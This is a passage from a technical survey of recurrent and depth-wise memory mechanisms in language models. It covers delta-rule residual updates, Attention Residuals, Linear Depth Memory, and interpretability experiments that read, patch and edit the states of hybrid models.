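$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \beta_l\,\big(v_l - k_l^\top x^{(l-1)}\big)\,k_l$$

The key $k_l$ is the layer's usual output, rescaled to length one. Two small added branches compute the target $v_l$ (a number between 0 and 4) and the write strength $\beta_l$ (between 0 and 2). The attention or feed-forward layer therefore determines only a direction, and $v_l$ sets how much of that direction the stream should contain.

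This is one gradient step on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(v_l - k_l^\top x)^2$, with $\beta_l$ as the learning rate. It multiplies the error by $1-\beta_l$ and leaves the part of $x$ orthogonal to the key unchanged. The formula is the same as for tokens, with the residual stream in place of the state, so the two-token example gives the same numbers here. With a stream of $(1, 0)$, a key of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a target of 1, a write strength of 1 gives $(1.24, 0.32)$, while adding the key gives $(1.6, 0.8)$.

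Zhang and colleagues also widen the stream to hold four numbers per feature instead of one. Each layer compresses this wider stream to an ordinary vector, processes it, and applies the same update to all four channels. The table gives the next-token loss on held-out text after about 49 billion training tokens.

| Residual update | 124M parameters | 354M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.854 | 2.605 |
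| Delta rule, one channel | 2.848 | 2.604 |
| One channel, without subtracting the old value | 2.861 | – |
| Delta rule, four channels | 2.833 | 2.576 |
| Four channels, without subtracting the old value | 2.841 | – |

The gain over addition is tiny with one channel, and at the larger size it could easily be chance, since each result comes from a single training run. The gain is larger with four channels, but much of it comes from the wider stream. Without the subtraction, the smaller model keeps almost two thirds of its improvement in loss, although its average accuracy on eight question-answering tests falls below that of the ordinary model. Hyper-Connections, a method that keeps several copies of the residual stream and mixes them with learned weights, reached 2.836 with four copies and no delta rule.

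The best evidence for error correction therefore comes from the two comparisons that change only the subtraction. Removing it raised the loss by 0.013 with one channel and by 0.008 with four. The four-channel model trained more than 20% slower than the ordinary model at both sizes.

### Attention over earlier layers

A layer can also look back at what each earlier layer wrote, instead of receiving only the running total. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaces the sum with a softmax-weighted average. The input to layer $l$ becomes

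$$a^{(l)} = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\delta^{(i)}\,\frac{\exp\big(w_l^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(\delta^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(w_l^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(\delta^{(j)})\big)}$$

Here $\delta^{(0)}$ is the token's embedding, $\mathrm{norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size, and $w_l$ is layer $l$'s learned query. The queries start at zero, which gives every earlier output the same weight. The average is then the ordinary residual stream divided by $l$, and the division has no effect because each layer normalizes its input. The model therefore starts out as an ordinary transformer, and training adjusts how much weight each layer gives to the outputs of earlier layers.

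Like softmax attention across tokens, this method adds to a list and takes no gradient step. Kimi Team tested it in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and reports better performance on every task it evaluated. A version that needs fewer resources sums the outputs within blocks of layers, then attends to the sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses this version with blocks of eight attention and feed-forward layers.

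What the layers attend to seems to matter a good deal. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that their reimplementation did worse than an ordinary transformer at larger sizes, with a perplexity of 18.58 against 17.43 at 7.6 billion parameters. Their reimplementation attended to the running total after each layer. Successive totals are nearly the same, so the softmax had little to choose between, and in deep layers the largest weight fell to about 0.2. When they attended to the change that each block of layers made, and added the result to the residual stream instead of replacing it, perplexity fell to 16.00. (The "delta" in their title refers to these changes and has nothing to do with the delta rule.)

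But *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) says that the original method already attends to separate layer outputs. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against attending to running totals than against the original design. The training runs were also short, with about 1.3 billion tokens for the 7.6-billion-parameter models.

### When depth and sequence use the same operator

Zhang, lead author on *Deep Delta Learning*, gives an exact condition under which attention over layers and attention over positions are the same operation. One token's vectors from every layer, $x_t^{(0)}, x_t^{(1)}, \dots, x_t^{(L)}$, form a sequence in which the layer number is the position. If each layer computes a query, key and value from its vector with the usual matrices and attends to the last $K$ entries, the result is exactly causal sliding-window attention on that sequence. It is full causal attention if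 the window reaches back to the embedding.

The condition excludes models that mix earlier layers with fixed learned weights, since they compute no attention scores. Attention Residuals nearly fits the formula, but its query is a separate learned constant for each layer, whereas the formula computes the query from the token's current vector. The equivalent design across tokens would need a separate learned query for every position, which is impractical because texts can be any length.

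The equivalence is also limited to the operation, which the two versions apply to quite different data. Attention over depth reads one column of the grid, so it cannot bring in information from other tokens. A model still needs ordinary attention or a recurrent state for that. Zhang adds that the token version runs better on current hardware, because sliding-window attention over tokens can reuse existing software and caches, while attention over depth has to keep earlier layers' vectors available and sometimes move them between chips. He recommends the token version for mixing nearby information and Deep Delta Learning for changing the residual stream.

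### Linear Depth Memory

Attention Residuals must store every earlier output. Linear Depth Memory, which González-Martínez and colleagues introduced in October 2026, compresses the outputs into a fixed-size matrix $S^{(l)}$. Each token has its own matrix, which passes from layer to layer alongside the ordinary residual stream. Before layer $l$ runs, a small network computes a query $q_{l-1}$ from the residual stream, and the layer receives $x^{(l-1)} + S^{(l-1)}q_{l-1}$. Afterward, the model stores the layer's output $\delta^{(l)}$ in the matrix under a key $k_l$.

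Storing each output by adding $\delta^{(l)}k_l^\top$ would give linear attention over depth. The researchers instead ask for the matrix that best reproduces all the outputs so far from their keys:

$$L_l(S) = \sum_{i=0}^{l}\lVert \delta^{(i)} - S k_i\rVert^2$$

This is the familiar least-squares problem with layers in place of tokens. The full version also has a learned weight for each pair, a forget gate $\alpha_l$ and a penalty on large entries of $S$. An algorithm called recursive least squares keeps the exact solution up to date as each pair arrives. Without the learned weights, the update is

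$$S^{(l)} = S^{(l-1)} + \big(\delta^{(l)} - S^{(l-1)}k_l\big)\,g_l^\top, \qquad g_l = \frac{P^{(l-1)}k_l}{\alpha_l + k_l^\top P^{(l-1)}k_l}$$

$$P^{(l)} = \frac{1}{\alpha_l}\Big(P^{(l-1)} - g_l\,k_l^\top P^{(l-1)}\Big)$$

The first equation is the delta rule with a corrected write key $g_l$. The matrix $P$ tracks the inverse of the overlaps between keys, so that a new write disturbs the earlier ones as little as possible. Tumma and colleagues derived the same correction for tokens. The original Mesa layer used the same recursion, which made it slow to train. This slowdown matters less across depth, because layers already run one after another.

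In the actual models, $P$ starts as the identity matrix, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. If two layers output the number 1 under the example keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the memory without forgetting is about $(0.62, 0.31)$. It returns only about 0.62 for each key, which is a worse fit to the target of 1 than the delta rule's 1.24 and 1.

The penalty matters less as more layers add pairs, but the fit remains approximate because the pairs come to outnumber the dimensions of the keys. The smaller of the two main models has 24 transformer blocks with two layers each, so by the end each token has 49 pairs to store, including its embedding, while the keys have only eight dimensions. The memory is therefore a compressed summary of the layers, even though it solves its penalized problem exactly.

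González-Martínez and colleagues trained their smaller models on 50 billion tokens and their larger ones on 100 billion, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The comparison includes mHC, a more stable version of Hyper-Connections. Accuracy is the average over seven tests, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Method | Perplexity, 400M | Perplexity, 1.5B | Accuracy %, 400M | Accuracy %, 1.5B |
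|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 12.73 | 9.48 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| mHC | 12.23 | 9.25 | 49.6 | 59.7 |
| Attention Residuals, in blocks | 12.12 | 9.26 | 50.6 | 59.4 |
| Linear Depth Memory | 12.08 | 9.15 | 50.5 | 59.7 |

Linear Depth Memory lowers perplexity by about 5% in the smaller model and 3.5% in the larger one. Its perplexity advantage over the other two methods is much smaller, and its accuracy roughly matches the better of the two at each size. It adds about 1% to the parameter count. In separate measurements on models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, it needed 10 to 17% more peak memory during training than an ordinary transformer.

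The researchers then replaced the solver in 400-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens. The ordinary transformer's perplexity was 0.78 higher than that of Linear Depth Memory. Replacing the exact solution with the delta rule raised perplexity by only 0.06, and replacing it with plain outer products raised it by 0.07. Plain outer products, the crudest solver, thus keep about nine tenths of the benefit. González-Martínez and colleagues take this as agreeing with the evidence from sequence models that more accurate solvers help. It does agree, but the effect is small in both cases. Most of the improvement comes from having a memory that later layers can query, regardless of how accurately it is fitted.

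Changing what the memory stores affected perplexity more than changing the solver did. Storing the running total instead of each layer's output raised perplexity by 0.33, which supports Luo and colleagues' point about redundant totals. Using a fixed query for each layer, as Attention Residuals does, raised it by 0.19, though that test also removed a gate on the query.

The main update rules for tokens now have counterparts across depth:

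| Rule | Across positions | Across depth |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything and attend to it | Softmax attention | Attention Residuals |
| Add an outer product | Linear attention | Linear Depth Memory with the simplest write |
| Write only the error | Delta rule | Deep Delta Learning |
| Solve least squares exactly | Mesa layer | Linear Depth Memory |

### Where the two axes still differ

In *Associative Memory, States, Attention, Optimization*, Bousquet (2026) finds the same family of updates across tokens, layers and the examples in ordinary training. He also lists ways the analogy fails, three of which concern the comparison between tokens and layers.

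Each layer has its own slow weights, while a recurrent layer applies the same weights at every position. Bousquet explains that positions must share weights because a text can be any length, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers and can have separate weights for each. He therefore describes depth as a composition of different functions rather than a recurrence. Explicit update rules remove only part of this difference. Deep Delta Learning uses one formula throughout, but each layer has its own branches for the target and write strength, so two layers can apply it quite differently. A looped transformer removes the remaining difference by reusing its layers.

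Forgetting is useful across tokens because recent words often matter more and the state has limited room. Bousquet argues that it is harmful across layers because every layer should contribute to the result. If a forget gate multiplied the residual stream by 0.9 at each of 48 layers, less than 1% of the embedding would remain at the end.

The newer models support a narrower version of his claim. When González-Martínez and colleagues kept only the latest layer's output in the residual stream, perplexity rose by 0.87, which made the model worse than an ordinary transformer even though it still had the depth memory. That change also removes the direct path that makes deep networks easier to train, so lost information may not be the only cause. Turning off the forget gates in the separate memory lowered perplexity by 0.01, which is too little to say whether they help or hurt. At every layer,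 Deep Delta Learning erases the residual stream's content along one direction, writes a new value there, and leaves the other directions unchanged. Its results got worse without the erasure. Replacing particular content across layers can evidently help, even if letting everything fade does not.

These models change the third difference most. Bousquet writes that no model on the depth axis has an independent loss for each step, and that only the training loss at the end of the network shapes what the layers do. His table of depth models leaves out Deep Delta Learning, which has a loss at each layer. Linear Depth Memory goes further, because its loss at each layer covers the outputs of all the layers so far. Depth therefore does not rule out a per-step loss, even though the models in his table lack one.

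Liu and colleagues' doubts about inner losses across tokens also apply to losses across layers, because outer training again determines the keys and values.

### A new example at each layer

In the regression construction, each layer is another iteration over the same examples, which come from the prompt. In Linear Depth Memory, each layer instead supplies a new example, consisting of its own key and output, and the memory learns online across depth, much as a Mesa layer does across tokens. Because the layers play different roles in the two algorithms, an explicit loss across depth does not confirm the older idea that a transformer's layers jointly solve the task in the prompt.

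More iterations over the same examples can bring the regression loss close to zero. In Linear Depth Memory, however, each layer adds another squared error to the sum, so unless the model forgets, the lowest achievable loss stays the same if the new output fits perfectly and rises otherwise. Deep Delta Learning has no loss shared across layers, because each layer sets a new target along a new direction and may undo part of what the previous layer wrote.

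The two kinds of loss also measure different things. A depth memory's loss measures how well later layers can retrieve what earlier layers wrote, not whether what they wrote is correct. For example, if a prompt contains several worked examples of a regression problem and the fifth layer's output contains a poor estimate of the answer, a depth memory that fits its data perfectly will return that estimate as accurately as it would a good one.

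Both claims could still be true of the same network, since its layers might refine an answer step by step and also use the depth memory to look up earlier results. The experiments on Linear Depth Memory cover ordinary language modeling, so they provide no evidence either way. Testing this would require training such a model on regression prompts and checking whether its error on the prompt's own examples falls from layer to layer.

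## What each reading lets an investigator measure and change

An explicit update rule is useful to an investigator even if it does not explain why a layer helps the network. Its quantities are computed in every forward pass, so the investigator can record them without training a probe. An ordinary transformer has nothing as convenient across depth, because its layers have no stated loss. But the recorded numbers are easy to misread, as experiments on trained models show.

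### Numbers that come with the update

*SPARE* (2026) expresses the Gated DeltaNet update as adding $\beta_t\, e_t k_t^\top$ to the shrunken state $\alpha_t S_{t-1}$. The vector $e_t = v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t$ is the written error, which *Linear Attention Architectures* describes as the part of the value that the memory does not already predict. If the keys have length one, the write has size $\beta_t\lVert e_t\rVert$, so plotting this number along a text shows where the layer writes most.

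The state is also a fitted map, so an investigator can apply it to any key, including one from much earlier in the text. Comparing $S_t k_i$ with $v_i$ shows how closely the state at position $t$ still maps key $i$ to its value.

The forget gates limit how long a write can last. At most a fraction $\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t$ of what the state held at position $s$ survives to position $t$. A constant gate of 0.99 removes half after 69 tokens, and a gate of 0.999 does so after 693. A write can fade much sooner, because the delta rule also erases along each new key. In the two-pair example with a gate of 0.9 and a write strength of 1, the gate alone would leave 0.9 of the first write. The second update also removes the part along its own key, which leaves $(0.576, -0.432)$, a vector of length 0.72.

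Before the write, the inner loss on the current pair measures how well the state predicts the new value. Measuring it again after the write adds no information, because for a key of length one the write always multiplies the error by $1-\beta_t$. The loss on earlier pairs measures how well the layer has retained them. The loss before the write can be low even if the layer has never processed the pair. In the two-pair example, the state already returns 0.6 for the second key when that pair arrives, only because the keys overlap and the values happen to match.

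Each quantity suggests an experiment:

| Quantity | Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| State $S_t$ | Replace it with the state from another text | Whether later outputs depend on what this layer stored |
| Written error $e_t$ | Delete one write | Whether later outputs depend on what the layer learned at this token |
| Write strength $\beta_t$ | Freeze the state by setting $\beta=0$ and $\alpha=1$ from some position on | Whether learning after that position helps |
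| Forget gate $\alpha_t$ | Raise it towards 1 | Whether the network benefits from forgetting |
| Inner loss | Retrain with a better or worse solver | Whether a closer fit makes a better model |

In *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the heads of Qwen3-Next, a released hybrid model, using only the heads' states. They computed each state's effective rank, the number of singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the state holds anything. In about half the heads, the effective rank climbed to its maximum as the text went on, and in the other half it stayed low. Each head stayed in the same group throughout a text and across prose, code and mathematics. They then removed each group in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent on two mathematics tests and on finding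 a fact planted in a long text.

| Model | Test | Intact | High-rank heads removed | Low-rank heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | MATH-500 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 25.0 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 100.0 | 96.9 | 75.0 |
| Instruct | Planted fact | 93.8 | 90.6 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | MATH-500 | 78.1 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Thinking | GSM8K | 96.9 | 90.6 | 75.0 |
| Thinking | Planted fact | 90.6 | 62.5 | 43.8 |

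They conclude that the high-rank heads are largely redundant, but removing those heads lowers the Thinking model's retrieval score from 90.6 to 62.5, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Every score corresponds to a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that each test had 32 questions. If so, the Instruct model missed one more planted fact without the high-rank heads, and the Thinking model missed nine more. The damage from removing low-rank heads is too large to be explained by such small samples. So a nearly full state is not necessarily more important, and rank alone doesn't show what a head contributes.

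### Deleting and replacing single writes

Deleting a write can mean two things, because a delta-rule update both erases an old value and adds a new one. In the two-pair example without a forget gate, skipping the whole second update leaves the state at $(1, 0)$, which returns 1 for the first key and 0.6 for the second. Removing only the new value keeps the erasure, so the state becomes $(0.64, -0.48)$, which returns 0.64 for the first key and 0 for the second.

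If an investigator skips the first update instead, the layer writes the second pair in full and ends at $(0.6, 0.8)$. Because the keys overlap, this state still returns 0.6 for the first key, although the layer never stored the first pair. An output that remains after a deletion may therefore come from a neighboring pair.

On the other hand, an edit to the state is easy to follow through the layer. The keys, values and gates come from the layer below, so on a fixed text the edit does not alter them. A change $\Delta S$ then evolves as

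$$\Delta S_t = \alpha_t\,\Delta S_{t-1}\,\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big)$$

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, derives this and simplifies it into a prediction. Suppose one adds an outer product $a b^\top$ to the state at position $s$. Let $u$ be the direction in the layer's output that raises the score of some candidate next word. At position $t$, the score should change by about

$$(\alpha_{s+1}\cdots\alpha_t)\,(b^\top q_t)\,(u^\top a)$$

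The three factors are how much survives the forget gates, how well the query matches, and how much the stored content favors the word. The formula leaves out erasures by later tokens, so it should work best when $b$ is nearly orthogonal to their keys. It also leaves out any processing of the change by later layers. In one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers, the formula explained a median of 98% of the variance in the measured changes across eight learned patterns. In a head of the 4-billion-parameter version and in a Mamba-2 model, it did slightly worse than predicting the average change every time.

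The learned patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the state from a small number of building blocks. Young made each block an outer product, the same shape as one of the model's own writes, then replaced single writes with the most active block. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, this swap disturbed the model's final prediction less than deleting the write did. But the deletion removes the new value and keeps the erasure, which makes it a harsher baseline than skipping the token's update. In the larger Qwen model, the swap beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance.

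The preprint does not settle how much a single write matters, because two of its results are hard to reconcile. In the main head, deleting one write moved the final distribution by a median of 1.09 nats, a large change. Yet deleting the writes at every position where the larger class of blocks was active raised the next-token loss by only 0.005 bits per token across 20 passages.

Young also used the formula to steer the model. For 300 contexts, the target was a word the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th as the next token. Writing the direction for that word into the state at three consecutive positions, at three times the usual size, made the word appear within 20 tokens 100% of the time, compared with 33.3% without the edit. Over all four kinds of target word, the rate rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. The same edit had no effect in Mamba-2.

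Freezing the state would test the combined effect of all the updates that would have followed. If the network's loss on later text rose after the freeze, those updates would have been useful. But part of the rise could occur because the slow weights were never trained with a frozen state. The experiment with extra inner steps has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues changed how test-time-training layers learn from every token, so their results do not show what any single update contributes.

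### The coordinates of a key have no fixed meaning

If the inner loss is zero, the state returns every value exactly. An investigator would then know that the layer had stored something, but not what it had stored, because the keys and values are unlabeled features produced by outer training. In linear attention, even the features are partly arbitrary.

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes the state as an associative memory that the queries address. An address works equally well in another coding system, as long as the writer and the reader both switch. Let $A$ be any invertible matrix, and change the keys and queries to

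$$k' = A k, \qquad q' = A^{-\top} q$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The state becomes $S' = \sum_i v_i (A k_i)^\top = S A^\top$, so the output is

$$S' q' = S A^\top A^{-\top} q = S q$$

This holds for every text. One can make the change in a real layer by replacing $W_K$ with $AW_K$ and $W_Q$ with $A^{-\top}W_Q$, provided that no other operation acts on the keys and queries. Both versions produce the same outputs, so a training loss computed from the outputs does not favor either one.

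The right choice of $A$ makes the two overlapping keys from the running example orthogonal. The table compares the two versions of the linear attention layer, using queries that originally equal the two keys.

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Queries | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) |
| State | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |
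| Outputs for the queries | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.6 and 1.6 |
| State applied to the keys | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1 and 1 |
| Squared-error loss on both pairs | 0.36 | 0 |

Both versions of the layer give the same outputs, but one has an inner loss of 0.36 and the other fits its pairs perfectly. The outputs of a linear attention layer therefore don't determine its squared error on the keys. The queries also now differ from keys they used to equal, so a mismatch between keys and queries need not affect the output.

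The delta rule allows far fewer changes of coordinates because it uses the key twice, to write and to look up the old value. In the new coordinates the lookup gives $S'k' = S A^\top A k$, which equals the old $S k$ for all keys and states only if $A^\top A = I$. That leaves rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Applying the table's change of coordinates to the delta rule would change its outputs from 1.24 and 1 to 1.6 and 1.6. In a delta-rule layer, the overlap between two keys is therefore meaningful, because it determines the interference, but the individual entries of a key are not. Rotations and reflections also leave singular values unchanged, so the rank measurements on Qwen3-Next do not depend on the coordinates of the keys.

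Kimi Delta Attention further narrows the choice of basis, because a rotation would mix channels that decay at different rates. If the gates vary freely, an investigator can only reorder the channels or flip their signs. Each channel then has at least one stable property, how quickly it decays, but this does not identify what the channel stores.

Under either rule, if only a matrix acts on the layer's output, the values can be multiplied by any invertible matrix and the later matrix can be adjusted to undo the change. For example, making the values ten times larger and the later matrix ten times smaller multiplies the squared-error loss by 100 but leaves the model's output the same. Raw inner losses therefore can't be compared between layers or models. Dividing the loss by its value for an empty memory, as Li and colleagues did for DeltaTTT, removes the effect of overall scale.

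The weight of each earlier token in an output does not depend on the coordinates. In linear attention, the weight of token $i$ at position $t$ is $k_i^\top q_t$, which the change of coordinates preserves. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) similarly rewrites Mamba layers as implicit attention matrices so that investigators can apply tools made for transformers. Mamba yields about a thousand times as many of these matrices as a transformer does, so inspecting them one by one is impractical.

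*Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy alone cannot show whether a linear model fails to store a fact or fails to read it back. In a delta-rule layer, an investigator could check by applying the state to the fact's original key. If the value comes back, the layer has kept the fact, and the query is the problem. In plain linear attention, the result of this test would depend on the choice of coordinates, as the table shows.

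Poor recall in a trained model may reflect what outer training taught the layer to store, rather than a limit of the update rule. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) studied DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and gated linear attention. Models with these layers learned substantial recall when trained directly on it, but ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce it.

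### Reading the answer at each layer

The per-layer reading lets an investigator measure the answer the network would give if it stopped after layer $l$. The investigator takes the residual stream at one position after that layer and passes it straight to the final output step. Fu and colleagues instead trained a separate output map for each layer. Both methods produce a curve of accuracy or error against depth for a single token.

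A steadily improving curve shows that the later layers make the answer easier to read out, but not which algorithm they use. In a regression on single numbers with a key of 1, a gradient step of size $\beta_l$ multiplies the error by $1-\beta_l$, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes can reproduce any falling sequence of errors. For example, step sizes of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 reduce a readout error of 1 to 0.5, 0.05 and then 0.04. Newton's method, or a lookup that the network completes in stages, could give the same curve.

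An investigator can skip or repeat layers to help tell whether they all apply one rule or do different jobs. If they apply one rule, skipping a layer should lose about one step of progress, and running one twice should do little harm. If they do different jobs, skipping certain layers should ruin the answer. For regression prompts, the investigator can also check the errors in the label slots.

Readouts, like probes, cannot show whether the model uses the information they find, but activation patching can. The investigator copies vectors from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) copies all the vectors up to some position at one layer, which form a stretch of one row on the grid. Copying a recurrent state replaces only what one layer carries from one column to the next.

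Several groups have applied patching to Mamba. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used it to investigate where the model recalls facts. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) partly reverse-engineered how the model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), the circuits with the strongest effect scored 0.72 for necessity but only 0.58 for sufficiency, so even these did not produce the behavior on their own.

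### How trained hybrid models look things up

An investigator who wants to know how a model answered a question using a definition from 2,000 tokens earlier needs to measure across both tokens and layers. Measurements across tokens show when a layer stored information and how long it kept that information. To find where the model formed its answer for a single token, the investigator has to compare layers at that token.

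Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, used both on released hybrid models. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one softmax attention layer. Each prompt lists eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asks for the value of one key.

The first experiment cut the network off after each layer in turn and read the answer from that layer's output. On six tests of general knowledge, accuracy rose gradually with depth. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until the cut included layer 19, a softmax layer, and then jumped two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. Judging by this curve alone, the layers below 19 appear to contribute nothing to retrieval.

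Interventions showed that the recurrent layers contribute to the answer, although the readout did not detect this. Disabling the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 0.05. The researchers also ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, stopping both runs just before the last token. They copied the states of layers 16 to 18 from the first run into the second, then let the second continue. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of two other blocks had no effect, and neither did copying the input to layers 16 to 18 at the last token. Layers 16 to 18 had stored which key the question was about, and the softmax layer used that to find the value. The readout could not detect this because the network had not yet found the answer at that point.

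An investigator who measured only how well these states recalled the list would have missed their contribution. The experiment replaced three whole states at once, so it doesn't show which tokens wrote the question into the state. Deleting single writes, as Young did, could identify them.

Zeng and colleagues also show why unchanged accuracy after disabling layers is weak evidence that those layers don't matter. Disabling layers 16 to 18 left accuracy at 1.00, but layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later softmax layers recovered the answer. In the 27-billion-parameter version, replacing any single block failed to redirect the answer, but replacing several together redirected it in 98% of cases.

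In their most surprising experiment, Zeng and colleagues replaced blocks in two Granite 4.0 models with the corresponding blocks from Qwen. Granite 4.0 is an independently trained family that uses Mamba-2 layers, so they fitted linear maps to translate between Qwen's vectors and Granite's.

| Granite model | Block removed | Simple linear map instead | Qwen block instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
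| 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The reverse swap worked for the smaller pair, with an accuracy of 0.95. For the larger pair it reached only 0.46, compared with 0.35 with no block and 0.75 for the intact model cut off at the same layer. The successful swaps fit the argument about coordinates, since the two models use different features and a linear map is enough to translate between them. These swaps worked even though the models correspond to different inner losses, the linear loss with a penalty for Mamba-2 and squared error for Gated DeltaNet. The task is artificial, however, with 100 short prompts in each format.

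Other studies of hybrids emphasize attention more. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that disabling attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval to 0%, and concludes that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. The experiment shows that attention is necessary, but it does not rule out a role for the recurrent layers. In Zeng's models, disabling a recurrent layer was almost as damaging.

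Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disabled nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. Accuracy on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on general knowledge stayed at 70%. They found a two-stage mechanism in both transformers and purely recurrent models. One head gathers the information in each answer option into that option's last token, and a head in a later layer picks among those tokens. They also tested pruned models whose last two layers kept only such heads, restricted to these two patterns. These models matched the MMLU accuracy of the intact models.

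The division of labor between the two heads is also evidence against the per-layer reading for lookups of this kind. Removing either head from a pruned Llama model reduced its MMLU accuracy from 66% to chance, and an optimizer that repeats one step would probably not fail so completely. In these lookups, the layers work more like a sequence of different steps than repetitions of the same one, although the same network could still refine other answers iteratively.

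Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, reached a different conclusion with models trained only on recall. Transformers linked each key to its value as they read the list, whereas most of the recurrent models seemed to make the link only at the end. Mamba also linked pairs early, but it used short convolutions that mix neighboring tokens before they reach the state. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small models and synthetic task. In the minimal recall circuit described in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), the convolution likewise joins each token to the previous one, and the state then stores the joined pairs. An investigator who edits only the state will therefore miss some of the information that moves between tokens.

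### The inner loss and the goals of the whole model

Designers choose the formula for an explicit inner loss before training, so a delta-rule layer has the same loss in an untrained network as in a trained one, and the same in an image classifier as in a language model. An investigator therefore can't tell from the formula alone what the model learned in training, including any goals.

Training determines the keys and values, and therefore what the layer fits. But according to the TTT-Linear paper, the inner loss is only a means to better next-token prediction. TTT-E2E is a partial exception because its inner loss is next-token prediction. Even there, an investigator can learn nothing from the inner loss about the model's objective that the outer training loss didn't already specify.

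A loss inferred from a trained network could be more informative, because training produced it. Von Oswald and colleagues call this case, where a network learns to run its own optimizer, mesa-optimization. But the regression losses they identified describe how a network predicts the next observation, which is very different from a goal that would guide a language model's behavior across different texts.
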